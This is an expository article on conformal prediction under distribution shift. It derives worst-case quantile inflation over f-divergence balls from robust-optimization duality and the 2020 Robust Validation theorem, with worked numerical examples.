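# Worst-case quantile inflation for conformal coverage over f-divergence balls

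## Conformal prediction and the problem of a shifted test distribution

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single guess with a set of outcomes and guarantees how often that set contains the true one. A user who asks for 90% gets sets that contain the truth at least 90% of the time, provided that new cases come from the same distribution as the data used to tune the sets. Often they don't, for example because a hospital's patients grow older or a factory replaces its sensors, and then the guarantee no longer holds. Worst-case quantile inflation restores it for every new distribution within a stated distance of the old one by setting the cut-off for the sets at a higher quantile of the old data.

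Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik described an early form of conformal prediction in 1998, and Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version, now the most widely used, in 2002 (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). The coverage guarantee requires no assumptions about the model, which may be badly wrong, or about the shape of the data's distribution. It holds at any sample size, unlike many statistical guarantees, which hold only in the limit of infinite data.

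### From a fitted model to a prediction set

Split conformal prediction starts with a fitted model and a calibration set of n cases that have known outcomes and were not used to fit the model. The user also picks a nonconformity score, a function s(x, y) that is large when the outcome y fits the model's prediction for the input x poorly.

1. Compute the score of each calibration case from its input and its true outcome.
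2. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. Here α is the error rate that the user will accept, 1−α is the target level, and the brackets mean rounding up.
3. For a new input x, return every outcome y whose score s(x, y) is at most q.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, illustrate this with an image classifier that outputs an estimated probability for each possible label. They hold out about 500 images and score each one as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The prediction set for a new image contains every label with estimated probability at least 1−q. This set might contain one label for an easy photograph of a squirrel and several for a blurred one. When the outcome is a number, the usual score is the absolute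 error, |y − prediction|, and the set is the interval extending q on either side of the prediction.

The choice of score does not affect the guarantee, but it largely determines whether the sets are useful. The absolute error gives every case an interval of the same width, even when the outcome is much noisier for some inputs than for others. Dividing the error by an estimate of the local noise lets the width vary. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that even a score of pure random noise yields valid sets, but each set is then a random sample of the labels, large enough to contain the right one at the required rate.

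### The rank argument

Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new case paired with its true outcome. The user does not yet know the outcome and so cannot compute Sₙ₊₁, but the prediction set contains the outcome exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q. The task is therefore to choose q so that Sₙ₊₁ exceeds it with probability at most α.

Suppose for now that no two scores are equal and that the n+1 cases are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. The user fixed the score function before looking at the calibration cases and applies it to all n+1 cases, so the scores are exchangeable too. The new case "has no special status amongst the calibration data" (*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning*, 2025), so when all n+1 scores are sorted together, its score is equally likely to land in each of the n+1 positions. The chance that its rank is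 k or lower is therefore k/(n+1).

The rank counts the new score among n+1 numbers, whereas the threshold comes from the n calibration scores alone, so the argument needs a link between the two. The new score is at most the k-th smallest calibration score if and only if fewer than k calibration scores lie below it, and that is the same as having rank k or lower among all n+1. Hence

P(Sₙ₊₁ ≤ k-th smallest calibration score) = k/(n+1).

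The smallest integer k that makes the right-hand side at least 1−α is ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, which is the rule in step 2. Rounding up adds less than one to k, so coverage also stays below 1−α + 1/(n+1), which makes the sets only slightly conservative.

Tied scores do not invalidate the coverage guarantee. The proof in *Temporal Conformal Prediction (TCP)* (2025) orders equal scores by independent random numbers, which makes the ranks distinct and uniform again. The actual prediction set keeps every outcome whose score equals the threshold, so ties can only raise coverage.

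For example, suppose a model predicts delivery times, the calibration set holds n = 19 past deliveries, and α = 0.1. Then (n+1)(1−α) = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold q is the 18th smallest of the 19 absolute errors, which is the second largest. If the two largest errors were 14 and 22 minutes, q is 14 minutes, and a predicted time of 40 minutes becomes the interval from 26 to 54. The new delivery falls outside its interval only if its error ranks 19th or 20th among the 20, which has probability 2/20, so coverage is exactly 90%.

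For n = 20, the rule selects the 19th smallest score, because ⌈0.9 × 21⌉ = ⌈18.9⌉ = 19. The plain 90% quantile of the 20 scores, which leaves out the "+1", is the 18th smallest and gives coverage of 18/21, or 85.7%. For n = 8, the rule requires the ninth smallest of eight scores, so by convention q is set to infinity and the method returns every possible outcome. A finite q at 90% coverage therefore requires at least nine calibration cases.

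The 90% coverage is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new case, so coverage with any single calibration set may be higher or lower. For independent cases with continuous scores, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the coverage of future cases, given a particular calibration set, exactly follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1−α)(n+1) and α(n+1). For the 19 deliveries this is Beta(18, 2), with mean 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 6.5 percentage points. With 499 calibration cases the standard deviation falls to about 1.3 points.

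### What breaks when the distribution changes

Cases are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool, even though they depend on one another. Exchangeable cases all have the same marginal distribution, so exchangeability fails if the new case follows a different distribution from the calibration cases.

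The calibration distribution P₀ is the distribution of the calibration scores, and the test distribution P is the distribution of the new case's score. When P differs from P₀, the new score may no longer be equally likely to take each position among the n+1 scores. The rest of the rank argument still holds, because the link between rank and threshold depends only on sorting and is true for any n+1 numbers.

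Suppose an observer sees the n+1 values without knowing which of them belongs to the new case. Under exchangeability, each value has probability 1/(n+1) of being the new one. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that under a shift, each value's probability is instead proportional to the likelihood ratio dP/dP₀ at that value, which measures how much more or less common such a value is under the new distribution than under the old one.

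In the delivery example, suppose a change of courier doubles the share of errors as large as the old worst tenth, from 10% to 20%. The share of smaller errors then drops from 90% to 80%, so the likelihood ratio is 2 for the large errors and 8/9 for the rest. If two of 20 pooled errors are large, the ratios add up to 2 × 2 + 18 × 8/9 = 20. Each large error therefore has probability 2/20 of belonging to the new delivery, compared with 1/20 under exchangeability. The new delivery has one of the two highest ranks with probability 4/20, so coverage falls from 90% to 80%, and this drop cannot be detected from the calibration data. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) measured such losses on real data.

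If the user knew the likelihood ratio, they could correct for the shift exactly by weighting each score by its ratio and taking the threshold from the weighted scores. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this restores the target level, and the ratio need only be known up to a constant factor. Estimating the ratio is realistic in two special cases. Under covariate shift only the distribution of the inputs changes, so the ratio depends on x alone, and under label shift only the distribution of the outcomes changes, so it depends on y alone. A general shift also changes how the outcome depends on the input. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, stress that data cannot identify this part, because at prediction time the user has the new inputs but not their outcomes. Even for pure covariate shift, Cauchois and colleagues regard estimating the ratio as hard when the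 inputs have many dimensions.

A user who expects some shift but does not know its form can still assume a limit on its size, which requires a measure of how far P is from P₀.

### f-divergences

Csiszár and Morimoto, in separate papers of 1963, and Ali and Silvey in 1966 studied a general family of such measures. For Csiszár's part, *A Lower Bound on Arbitrary f-Divergences in Terms of the Total Variation* (2009) and *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) both cite a later paper, from 1967. Each member of the family comes from a convex function f with f(1) = 0, its generator. The f-divergence of P from P₀ is the average of f(dP/dP₀) under P₀:

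D_f(P || P₀) = E_{P₀}[ f(dP/dP₀) ].

For distributions on finitely many values, with probabilities pᵢ and p⁰ᵢ, the divergence is the sum of p⁰ᵢ · f(pᵢ/p⁰ᵢ). If the distributions agree, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. The ratio averages to 1 under P₀ and f is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the divergence is never negative. If f is strictly convex at 1, only identical distributions have divergence 0.

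Three generators matter below. The listed values are for the courier example, where the ratio is 2 on a set of P₀-probability 1/10 and 8/9 elsewhere.

- Chi-squared divergence, f(t) = (t−1)². This is the variance of the likelihood ratio under P₀. In the example it is 0.1 × 1² + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 0.111.
- Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy, f(t) = t log t with the natural logarithm. This is the average of log(dP/dP₀) under P. In the example it is 0.2 log 2 + 0.8 log(8/9) = 0.044.
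- Total variation distance, f(t) = ½|t−1|. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and P₀ give to any one event. In the example it is 0.1, the ten points of coverage that the shift cost.

An f-divergence generally depends on the order of its arguments. In conformal prediction under shift, the test distribution comes first and the calibration distribution P₀ second, so the average is over P₀, from which the user has data. Swapping the two changes the chi-squared divergence in the example from 0.111 to 0.0625 and the Kullback–Leibler divergence from 0.044 to 0.037. Total variation is symmetric and stays at 0.1.

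The formula with dP/dP₀ assumes that P puts no mass where P₀ has none. Nishiyama and Sason (2020) state the definition that covers the remaining cases in *On Relations Between the Relative Entropy and χ²-Divergence, Generalizations and Applications*. If P puts mass a where P₀ has none, that mass adds a times the limit of f(u)/u as u goes to infinity. For chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler the limit is infinite, so a finite divergence rules such mass out. Cauchois and colleagues restrict their theory to generators with an infinite limit, which they call 1-coercive. For total variation the limit is ½, so such mass adds only a finite amount to the divergence.

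### Factors of two

Published formulas for these divergences do not all use the same scale. The generators (t−1)² and t²−1 give the same chi-squared divergence, because they differ by a multiple of t−1, which averages to zero under P₀. A constant factor, however, changes the value. Nishiyama and Sason define total variation with |t−1|, whereas Sason (2014), in *Tight Bounds for Symmetric Divergence Measures and a Refined Bound*, uses ½|t−1|, so the courier shift has size 0.2 under the first definition and 0.1 under the second. For chi-squared, a factor of ½ often comes from an information-geometry normalization, described in *On power chi expansions of f-divergences* (2019), that requires the second derivative of f at 1 to equal 1. Under that rule t log t needs no change, but (t−1)² becomes ½(t−1)², and the courier shift shrinks from 0.111 to 0.056.

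Sometimes the scale changes within a single paper. Cauchois and colleagues define chi-squared with ½(t−1)², then give a closed formula labeled (t−1)² that is correct for ½(t−1)². Ai and Ren define total variation with ½|t−1|, but their condition that the error rate be at least half the permitted divergence is correct for |t−1|. For ½|t−1|, the error rate must be at least the full permitted divergence. Such mistakes matter in practice because a user who measures a shift as 0.056 with ½(t−1)² and enters that number into a formula for (t−1)² guards against only half the measured divergence.

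### The ball and the question

For a generator f and a radius ρ ≥ 0, the f-divergence ball around P₀ is the set of all distributions P with D_f(P || P₀) ≤ ρ. It contains P₀ and every test distribution for which the user wants coverage to hold. When ρ = 0, the ball contains only P₀ for any of the three generators, and ordinary conformal prediction suffices.

The ball contains distributions of the score, a single number, whereas real shifts affect whole cases, such as images with their labels or patients with their diagnoses. By the data processing inequality, mapping two distributions through the same function never increases the f-divergence between them. As Cauchois and colleagues note, any shift of the whole cases with divergence at most ρ therefore produces a score distribution within divergence ρ of the original. So coverage over the ball of score distributions implies coverage under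 all those shifts, whatever the dimension of the inputs.

An infinite threshold would always cover but would be useless, so the user wants the smallest threshold q for which P(S ≤ q) ≥ 1−α holds for every P in the ball. For a single known P, this q is the (1−α) quantile of S under P. For the whole ball, it is the largest of these quantiles, called the worst-case quantile.

A threshold corrected for one suspected shift can still fail under another in the same ball. In the courier example, raising the threshold from the 90% point of P₀ to its 95% point restores 90% coverage if the extra errors spread evenly over the old worst tenth, because the 5% of P₀ beyond the threshold doubles to 10%. A different distribution could raise the probability of the worst twentieth from 5% to 12% and scale the rest down evenly. Its chi-squared divergence is 0.07²/(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.103, less than the courier's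 0.111, so it lies in the same ball, but the raised threshold covers only 88% of cases under it. The user therefore needs a threshold that keeps coverage at 1−α or above for every distribution in the ball, ideally one that can be computed from the calibration scores without searching through those distributions.

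## The duality argument in robust optimization, 2012 to 2016

Operations researchers solved this problem in 2012, eight years before the result entered conformal prediction. They were studying plans that must stay safe even if the probabilities they rely on are somewhat wrong. They found that a plan is safe for every distribution in an f-divergence ball exactly when it meets an ordinary safety requirement under the original distribution with a smaller permitted error rate.

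### Chance constraints

A chance constraint requires a decision to satisfy some condition with probability at least 1−α. An investor, for example, may want a portfolio whose return reaches a target with probability 95%, so that α = 0.05. Let u be the decision, ξ the random quantities that affect it, and H(u, ξ) a number that is positive when the decision fails. The constraint is then

P₀(H(u, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1−α.

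*Data-driven Chance Constrained Stochastic Program* (Jiang and Guan, 2013) traces chance constraints back to a 1958 paper on heating oil by Charnes and colleagues. Most of the later literature assumed that the planner knows the true distribution P₀. In practice the planner estimates P₀ from past data, and a decision that just meets the constraint under the estimate may violate it under P₀.

The robust version therefore requires P(H(u, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1−α for every P in a set around P₀. Earlier authors had mostly defined this set by a known mean and covariance. In 2006, Erdoğan and Iyengar used a ball in the Prohorov metric, another measure of distance between distributions. An f-divergence ball gives infinitely many constraints, one for each distribution in the ball.

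Choosing a conformal threshold q for a whole f-divergence ball is a problem of this kind. The decision is q, the random quantity is the new case's score S, and the decision fails when S > q.

Jiang and Guan posted a first version of their paper in July 2012 and treated f-divergences in general. Hu and Hong, in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, posted in November 2012, treated the Kullback–Leibler case and noted that Jiang and Guan had derived a similar result by a different approach. Jiang and Guan's journal version (2016) added a footnote about the order of the two postings. Both pairs proved that the robust constraint holds if and only if

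P₀(H(u, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1−α′,

where the adjusted risk level α′ is at most α and depends only on α, the radius ρ and the generator f. The proof rests on Lagrangian duality, which turns a maximization under constraints into a minimization over a few numbers.

### The worst case as a search over likelihood ratios

Let A be the event that the decision fails, and let p = P₀(A). The robust constraint holds if the largest value of P(A) over the ball is at most α, so we need to find that value.

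A search over distributions is awkward, but each P in the ball has a likelihood ratio L = dP/dP₀, and every quantity in the problem is an average of some function of L under P₀. (This assumes that P puts no mass where P₀ has none.) Write E₀ for the average under P₀ and 1_A for the indicator of A, which equals 1 when A happens and 0 otherwise. Then P(A) = E₀[L·1_A] and D_f(P || P₀) = E₀[f(L)]. A function L ≥ 0 is the likelihood ratio of some distribution exactly when E₀[L] = 1. The problem becomes:

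maximize E₀[L·1_A] over L ≥ 0, subject to E₀[f(L)] ≤ ρ and E₀[L] = 1.

The objective is linear in L, and the divergence constraint is convex because f is, so the problem is convex even though L has a separate value at every possible outcome.

### Multipliers and the convex conjugate

The next step attaches a multiplier λ ≥ 0 to the radius and a multiplier η, of either sign, to the total mass, and moves both constraints into the objective:

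E₀[L·1_A] + λ(ρ − E₀[f(L)]) + η(1 − E₀[L]).

If L satisfies the constraints, the second term is at least zero and the third is exactly zero, so the whole expression is at least P(A). Its maximum over all L ≥ 0, with the constraints now dropped, is therefore an upper bound on the worst-case probability. This is true for every choice of λ and η. Collecting the terms in L gives

λρ + η + E₀[(1_A − η)L − λf(L)].

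With the constraints gone, nothing ties the value of L at one outcome to its value at another, so the maximization splits into a separate problem for each outcome. Where A happens, the best value of L is the t ≥ 0 that maximizes (1−η)t − λf(t). Elsewhere it is the t that maximizes −ηt − λf(t). The solution of such problems is the convex conjugate of f,

f*(s) = sup over t ≥ 0 of [st − f(t)],

which measures how far the line st can rise above the curve f(t). For the generator t log t, the maximum is at t = e^(s−1), and f*(s) = e^(s−1). For (t−1)², the conjugate is s + s²/4 when s ≥ −2, and −1 for smaller s. The conjugate never decreases as s grows, because t cannot be negative.

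With s = (1−η)/λ on A and s = −η/λ off A, the upper bound is

λρ + η + λ[p f*((1−η)/λ) + (1−p) f*(−η/λ)].

The smallest such bound, over all λ ≥ 0 and all η, is the dual of the original problem. (At λ = 0 the last term stands for its limit.)

This expression depends on P₀ only through p. The indicator takes two values, so the conjugate does too, and its average under P₀ depends only on the weights p and 1−p. This holds whether P₀ is continuous or discrete, and whether ξ is a single number or an image.

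For other losses this simplification fails. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, with a journal version in 2013, had already derived the dual for the expected value of a general loss when ξ has finitely many possible values. If outcome i has probability p⁰ᵢ and loss hᵢ, the worst-case expected loss is the minimum over λ and η of

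λρ + η + λ Σᵢ p⁰ᵢ f*((hᵢ − η)/λ).

This depends on the probability of each loss value, and the chance constraint is the special case in which every loss is 0 or 1.

Hu and Hong also note that if the loss has a heavy right tail under P₀, its worst-case expectation over a Kullback–Leibler ball is infinite, however small the radius. Worst-case probabilities are always finite because the indicator is at most 1, so the argument also covers conformal scores with very heavy tails.

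In a keynote lecture, *Robust Optimization of Uncertain Optimization Problems Affected by Ambiguous Probability Distributions*, Ben-Tal (2019) presented a test of the general dual on a retailer who orders 12 items for a single season. Demand for each item was low, medium or high, with probabilities estimated from samples of 10 to 1,000 observations. Ben-Tal compared the ordinary and robust orders under 10,000 hypothetical true probability vectors. The robust orders had a higher average return and a much narrower range of returns, and they avoided large losses. About 95% of those vectors lay within a chi-squared ball whose radius was set by the sample size, so the test mainly shows the benefit when the true probabilities are near the estimated ones.

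### Why the bound is exact

So far the dual is only an upper bound, which is enough to make the adjusted level safe. For the level to be exact, the bound must equal the worst-case probability, a property called strong duality.

Strong duality holds whenever the radius ρ is positive, because v(r), the largest value of P(A) over a ball of radius r, is a concave function of r. A mixture of two distributions gives A the weighted average of their probabilities, and by convexity its divergence is at most the weighted average of theirs.

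If ρ > 0, then ρ lies in the interior of the domain of v. Since v is concave, some line of finite slope λ touches it at ρ and never falls below it. A distribution with divergence r then has P(A) at most v(ρ) + λ(r − ρ), so P(A) + λ(ρ − r) ≤ v(ρ). The first two terms of the Lagrangian expression therefore never exceed the true worst case for any L of total mass 1. The same argument gives η, since L can have total mass slightly above or below 1. The bound then equals v(ρ).

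The slope λ is also the rate at which the worst-case probability rises as the ball grows. The argument fails at ρ = 0 because ρ is at the edge of its range. For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, v rises vertically from p at that point, so no finite λ achieves the minimum, although the bound approaches p as λ grows without limit. Optimization textbooks call the general requirement Slater's condition, which is that some candidate must satisfy the inequality constraint strictly. When ρ > 0, L = 1 does so because P₀ has divergence zero from itself. Ben-Tal's lecture also states the theorem for ρ > 0.

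Hu and Hong proved equality for the Kullback–Leibler case more directly, by giving an optimal pair of λ and L. For an event A, their worst-case likelihood ratio is proportional to e^(1/λ) on A and to 1 elsewhere. The worst-case distribution therefore scales up all probabilities within A by one constant factor and scales down all probabilities outside A by another.

### From the dual to an adjusted risk level

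By strong duality, the worst-case probability is at most α exactly when some λ > 0 and η satisfy

λρ + η + λ[p f*((1−η)/λ) + (1−p) f*(−η/λ)] ≤ α.

The value λ = 0 is not needed. If p > 0 and the generator is coercive, setting λ = 0 gives only the trivial bound P(A) ≤ 1.

The inequality is linear in p, so p can be isolated. Substituting z = 1/λ and w = −η/λ shows that the robust constraint holds exactly when p is at most

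α′ = sup over z > 0 and w of [αz + w − ρ − f*(w)] / [f*(w+z) − f*(w)].

This rearranges Jiang and Guan's general formula. The denominator is never negative, because f* is nondecreasing. If it is zero, the multipliers give a bound of at least 1, so the search can skip them. If the supremum is negative, α′ becomes 0 and the decision is allowed to fail only on events of P₀-probability zero.

Jiang and Guan prove the formula when f is coercive or P₀ has positive density everywhere. If neither condition holds, the formula can fail. For example, a test distribution in a total variation ball of radius 0.2 can give probability 0.2 to an event that has probability zero under P₀. So if α = 0.1, even requiring P₀(A) = 0 does not keep P(A) below α.

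The formula depends only on α, ρ and f, so a user can compute α′ once and apply it to any model and data. In conformal prediction, a threshold q is safe exactly when P₀(S > q) ≤ α′, so the smallest safe threshold is the (1−α′) quantile of the calibration distribution. The inflated level β is 1−α′.

Hu and Hong also stated the result for value-at-risk, the finance term for a quantile of a loss distribution. They proved that minimizing the worst-case value-at-risk over a Kullback–Leibler ball is the same as minimizing the ordinary value-at-risk under P₀ at the adjusted level.

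### The Kullback–Leibler case

For f(t) = t log t the conjugate is e^(s−1), and the dual expression becomes

λρ + η + λe^(−η/λ − 1)·M, where M = pe^(1/λ) + 1 − p.

For fixed λ, setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives e^(−η/λ − 1)·M = 1, so η = λ(log M − 1). Substituting this value cancels two terms and leaves

λρ + λ log(1 + p(e^(1/λ) − 1)).

The robust constraint holds if this is at most α for some λ > 0. Dividing by λ, taking exponentials and solving for p turns the condition into

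p ≤ (e^(α/λ − ρ) − 1) / (e^(1/λ) − 1).

Now let x = e^(−1/λ), which runs from 0 to 1 as λ runs from 0 to infinity. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by x gives

α′ = sup over x in (0, 1) of (e^(−ρ)x^(1−α) − x) / (1 − x).

Jiang and Guan derive the same expression from the generator t log t − t + 1, which defines the same divergence. Hu and Hong write it with 1/x − 1 as the variable.

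For small x the numerator is positive, because x^(1−α) shrinks more slowly than x. The supremum is therefore positive for every radius. Hu and Hong contrast this with the Prohorov ball of Erdoğan and Iyengar, whose radius cannot exceed the permitted error rate. A positive level may still be too small to use. For α = 0.1 and ρ = 1, their table lists α′ as about 1.8 in a million.

Finding the best x takes a search in one dimension. Jiang and Guan show that it is the solution in (0, 1) of

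x^α = e^(−ρ)(αx + 1 − α).

Bisection, which repeatedly halves the interval containing the solution, finds x to within one millionth in 20 steps. For α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, the search ends at x ≈ 0.152, which gives α′ ≈ 0.0166. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of the field, also credits Hu and colleagues with a bisection search for general f-divergences.

Substituting the equation for x into the formula for α′ simplifies it to α′ = αx/(αx + 1 − α). In terms of odds, this is

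α′/(1−α′) = x · α/(1−α).

The adjustment therefore multiplies the odds of failure by x. The worst-case distribution multiplies them by e^(1/λ) = 1/x, which brings them back to exactly the odds the user permitted. Eliminating x as well, Jiang and Guan obtained a direct relation between the two levels:

ρ = α log(α/α′) + (1−α) log((1−α)/(1−α′)).

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions on "failure" and "no failure", one with failure probability α and the other with α′. The 2020 theorem gives this equation without any multipliers. Jiang and Guan solved the general formula in closed form for chi-squared divergence and total variation.

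### Where the radius came from

These researchers used the ball to represent estimation error. Suppose a planner sorts N independent past observations into m categories and takes P₀ to be the observed frequencies. The true distribution P is then close to P₀, and statistical theory describes how close. For large N, the quantity 2N·D_f(P || P₀)/f″(1) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with m−1 degrees of freedom. Ben-Tal and colleagues and Jiang and Guan both use this fact to set the radius:

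ρ = f″(1)·c/(2N),

where c is, for example, the 95% quantile of that chi-squared distribution. The factor f″(1) makes the rule give the same ball whether the generator is (t−1)² or half of it.

This radius shrinks as data accumulate. If 1 is the only minimizer of f, Jiang and Guan prove that α′ then rises to α, so the adjustment for robustness eventually vanishes. They call the rate at which α′ grows with N the "value of data". The growth can be slow, and they conclude that with 30 categories more than 2,000 observations are needed before α′ is close to α. This is consistent with the formula above, which gives a Kullback–Leibler radius of 42.6/4,000, or about 0.011, at N = 2,000. Even at the slightly smaller radius of 0.01, Hu and Hong's table reduces a permitted error rate of 10% to 6.3%.

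In conformal prediction, the ball represents a real difference between the calibration and test distributions, which does not shrink with more calibration data. The formula for α′ carries over unchanged from robust optimization, but ρ has to be chosen by a different rule.

### Perturbed risk levels after 2016

Jiang and Guan called α′ the perturbed risk level. Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024), in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*, define it for any set of distributions, whether or not a divergence defines the set. It is the largest level such that every event with probability at most that level under P₀ has probability at most α under each distribution in the set. They apply it to decisions computed from random samples and compare several ways of measuring distance between distributions.

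Heinlein and colleagues study a sampling method in which a planner draws N values of ξ from P₀ and chooses the best decision that works for all of them. Existing theory bounds the probability that this decision's failure rate under P₀ exceeds a given level. The paper shows that evaluating this bound at α′ instead of α makes it valid for every distribution in the set.

They tested this on a simulated control problem with 1,000 sampled disturbances, spread evenly over a square. The actual disturbances came only from the square's four corners, where they were four times as dense as the samples. They repeated the experiment 800 times and estimated each failure rate from 40,000 simulated runs. Their bounds were slightly above the observed rates.

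To compare distances, Heinlein and colleagues took 25 normal distributions with means between −1 and 1 and standard deviations between 1 and 2. For each distance, they found the normal distribution P₀ whose ball needs the smallest radius to contain all 25, then computed α′ for α = 0.01. The result was 0.0003 for the chi-squared ball, and 0 in their table for the Kullback–Leibler, Hellinger and total variation balls. The zero for Kullback–Leibler must be due to rounding, since α′ is always positive there, and Jiang and Guan's relation gives about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

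The best result, 0.0049, came from a limit on the likelihood ratio. If no distribution in the set makes any event more than M times as likely as P₀ does, then P(A) ≤ M·P₀(A) and α′ = α/M, so the ratio α′/α is the same at every risk level. Under the other distances, this ratio falls toward zero as α shrinks, or the adjustment stops working, because a rare event can become many times more likely while the divergence stays small. In this example, the likelihood-ratio limit gave the highest α′ for every α below 0.4, and the other distances gave higher values above that.

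Each of these levels applies to a different P₀, so they are not directly comparable, but the thresholds they imply are. For the event that the variable exceeds q, the reported values give a threshold of about 5.4 for the likelihood-ratio limit, 6.1 for chi-squared and 10.5 for Kullback–Leibler. The likelihood-ratio limit is still the best of the three, though its advantage over chi-squared is much smaller than one would expect from the levels 0.0049 and 0.0003.

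That advantage also depends on being able to choose P₀. The likelihood-ratio limit required a wide P₀, with a standard deviation of 2.03, because the ratio of two normal densities is unbounded when the numerator has the larger standard deviation. Heinlein and colleagues treat P₀ as the designer's choice. In conformal prediction the calibration data fix P₀, so the user cannot widen it to cover a test distribution with heavier tails.

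## The 2020 theorem on worst-case quantiles

The adjusted risk level entered conformal prediction in August 2020, when Cauchois and colleagues posted *Robust Validation*. The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published the paper in its 2024 volume. The paper cites the article by Ben-Tal and colleagues but neither Jiang and Guan nor Hu and Hong. Its proof reaches the same level without multipliers, by comparing distributions on two outcomes.

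Machine learning researchers had mostly used f-divergence balls for training, looking for the model with the smallest worst-case average loss over the ball. Cauchois and colleagues object that such models are often conservative, seem to give up accuracy for robustness and may still fail under natural shifts. The models also come with few tools for checking their performance on new data. Cauchois and colleagues therefore start with a model already fitted by any method and choose a threshold at which its prediction sets stay valid.

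Cauchois and colleagues also do not restrict the kind of shift. They follow Michael Jordan's argument that covariate shifts are no more plausible in practice than more general ones, especially when unobserved variables affect the data.

### The statement

Write τ for the target level 1−α. The β-quantile of a distribution is the smallest number s at which the probability of a score of s or less reaches β. Finding the worst-case τ-quantile seems to require a search over every distribution in the ball. The theorem replaces the search with a calculation about two outcomes, "covered" and "missed". Let

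h(β, z) = β f(z/β) + (1−β) f((1−z)/(1−β)).

This is the f-divergence between a distribution that gives "covered" probability z and one that gives it probability β. Two functions follow from it:

- The worst-case coverage function g(β) is the smallest z between 0 and 1 with h(β, z) ≤ ρ.
- Its inverse g⁻¹(τ) is the largest β between 0 and 1 with g(β) ≤ τ.

Proposition 1 of the paper states that, for every calibration distribution P₀, the worst-case τ-quantile over the ball is the quantile of P₀ at the inflated level β = g⁻¹(τ).

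With f(t) = (t−1)², the shift in the courier example has chi-squared divergence h(0.9, 0.8) = 1/9, so g(0.9) = 0.8 if ρ = 1/9. A threshold at the 90% point of the old errors then keeps at least 80% coverage under every distribution in the ball, and exactly 80% under the courier shift.

### Redrawing the score

Fix a threshold t and let F₀(t) be the probability under P₀ that the score S is at most t. The main step of the proof is to show that the smallest probability of {S ≤ t} over the ball is g(F₀(t)). Suppose for now that β = F₀(t) lies strictly between 0 and 1.

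Take any distribution P in the ball, and let z be the probability it gives to {S ≤ t}. Cauchois and colleagues pass P through a kernel, a random rule that turns one score into another:

1. Draw a score from P and note only whether it lies above t.
2. Discard its value.
3. Draw a new score from P₀, restricted to the same side of t.

The kernel leaves P₀ unchanged, because each side keeps its probability and its shape. It maps P to a new distribution P̃ that still gives {S ≤ t} probability z but has the shape of P₀ on each side.

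The data processing inequality holds for random rules as well as for functions, so P̃ is no farther from P₀ than P is and also lies in the ball.

Here the inequality takes only a few lines to verify. Let L = dP/dP₀ be the likelihood ratio, and suppose that P puts no mass where P₀ has none. Under P₀, the average of L over scores up to t is z/β, since P gives those scores total probability z and P₀ gives them β. Because f is convex, Jensen's inequality makes the average of f(L) over the same scores at least f(z/β). Above t, the average of f(L) is likewise at least f((1−z)/(1−β)). Weighting the two sides by β and 1−β gives

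D_f(P || P₀) ≥ h(β, z).

The right-hand side is exactly the divergence of P̃, whose likelihood ratio is constant on each side of t.

For example, suppose the share of errors in the old worst tenth doubles to 20%, as with the courier, but all the extra probability falls on the worst twentieth. The likelihood ratio is then 3 on the worst twentieth, 1 on the next twentieth and 8/9 on the rest, and the chi-squared divergence is 0.05 × 4 + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 0.211. The kernel spreads the extra probability evenly over the worst tenth, which gives the courier shift and lowers the divergence to 0.111. Both shifts reduce coverage at the old 90% point to 80%, but the uneven one has the larger divergence.

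Every P in the ball has D_f(P || P₀) ≤ ρ, so h(β, z) ≤ ρ and therefore z ≥ g(β). Some distribution in the ball attains this lower bound on coverage. We can construct it by rescaling P₀ by one constant where S ≤ t and another where S > t, chosen so that {S ≤ t} has probability g(β). The resulting distribution has divergence h(β, g(β)) ≤ ρ, so it lies in the ball.

### The worst-case distribution

The distribution that reaches the floor multiplies the probability of every score up to t by g(β)/β and of every score above t by (1−g(β))/(1−β). Hu and Hong had used duality to find the same two-constant form for the Kullback–Leibler ball. The kernel argument gives this form for every generator, without calculus.

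For a 90% target and ρ = 1/9, the inflated level, calculated below, is β ≈ 0.963. At the corresponding threshold, the worst-case distribution raises the probability of a miss from about 3.7% to exactly 10%, a factor of about 2.70, and multiplies the probabilities of all other scores by about 0.935.

In general, no single distribution in the ball is worst for all thresholds. As a function of t, g(F₀(t)) looks like a distribution function, but for a chi-squared ball and continuous scores, the distribution it defines has infinite chi-squared divergence from P₀. This is because the slope of g grows like 1/√(1−β) near β = 1, so the integral of its square is infinite. Conformal prediction is unaffected because the user picks one threshold, and only the worst case for that threshold matters.

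### The shape of g

Turning a lower bound on coverage into a threshold requires inverting g, so g must rise steadily. Cauchois and colleagues derive the properties of g from convexity.

The function h is jointly convex in β and z, because β f(z/β) is the perspective of the convex function f, a rescaling that preserves convexity. If z₁ is feasible for β₁ and z₂ for β₂, then the average of z₁ and z₂ is feasible for the average of β₁ and β₂. So g at the midpoint of β₁ and β₂ is at most the average of g(β₁) and g(β₂). The same argument works for any other weights, so g is convex.

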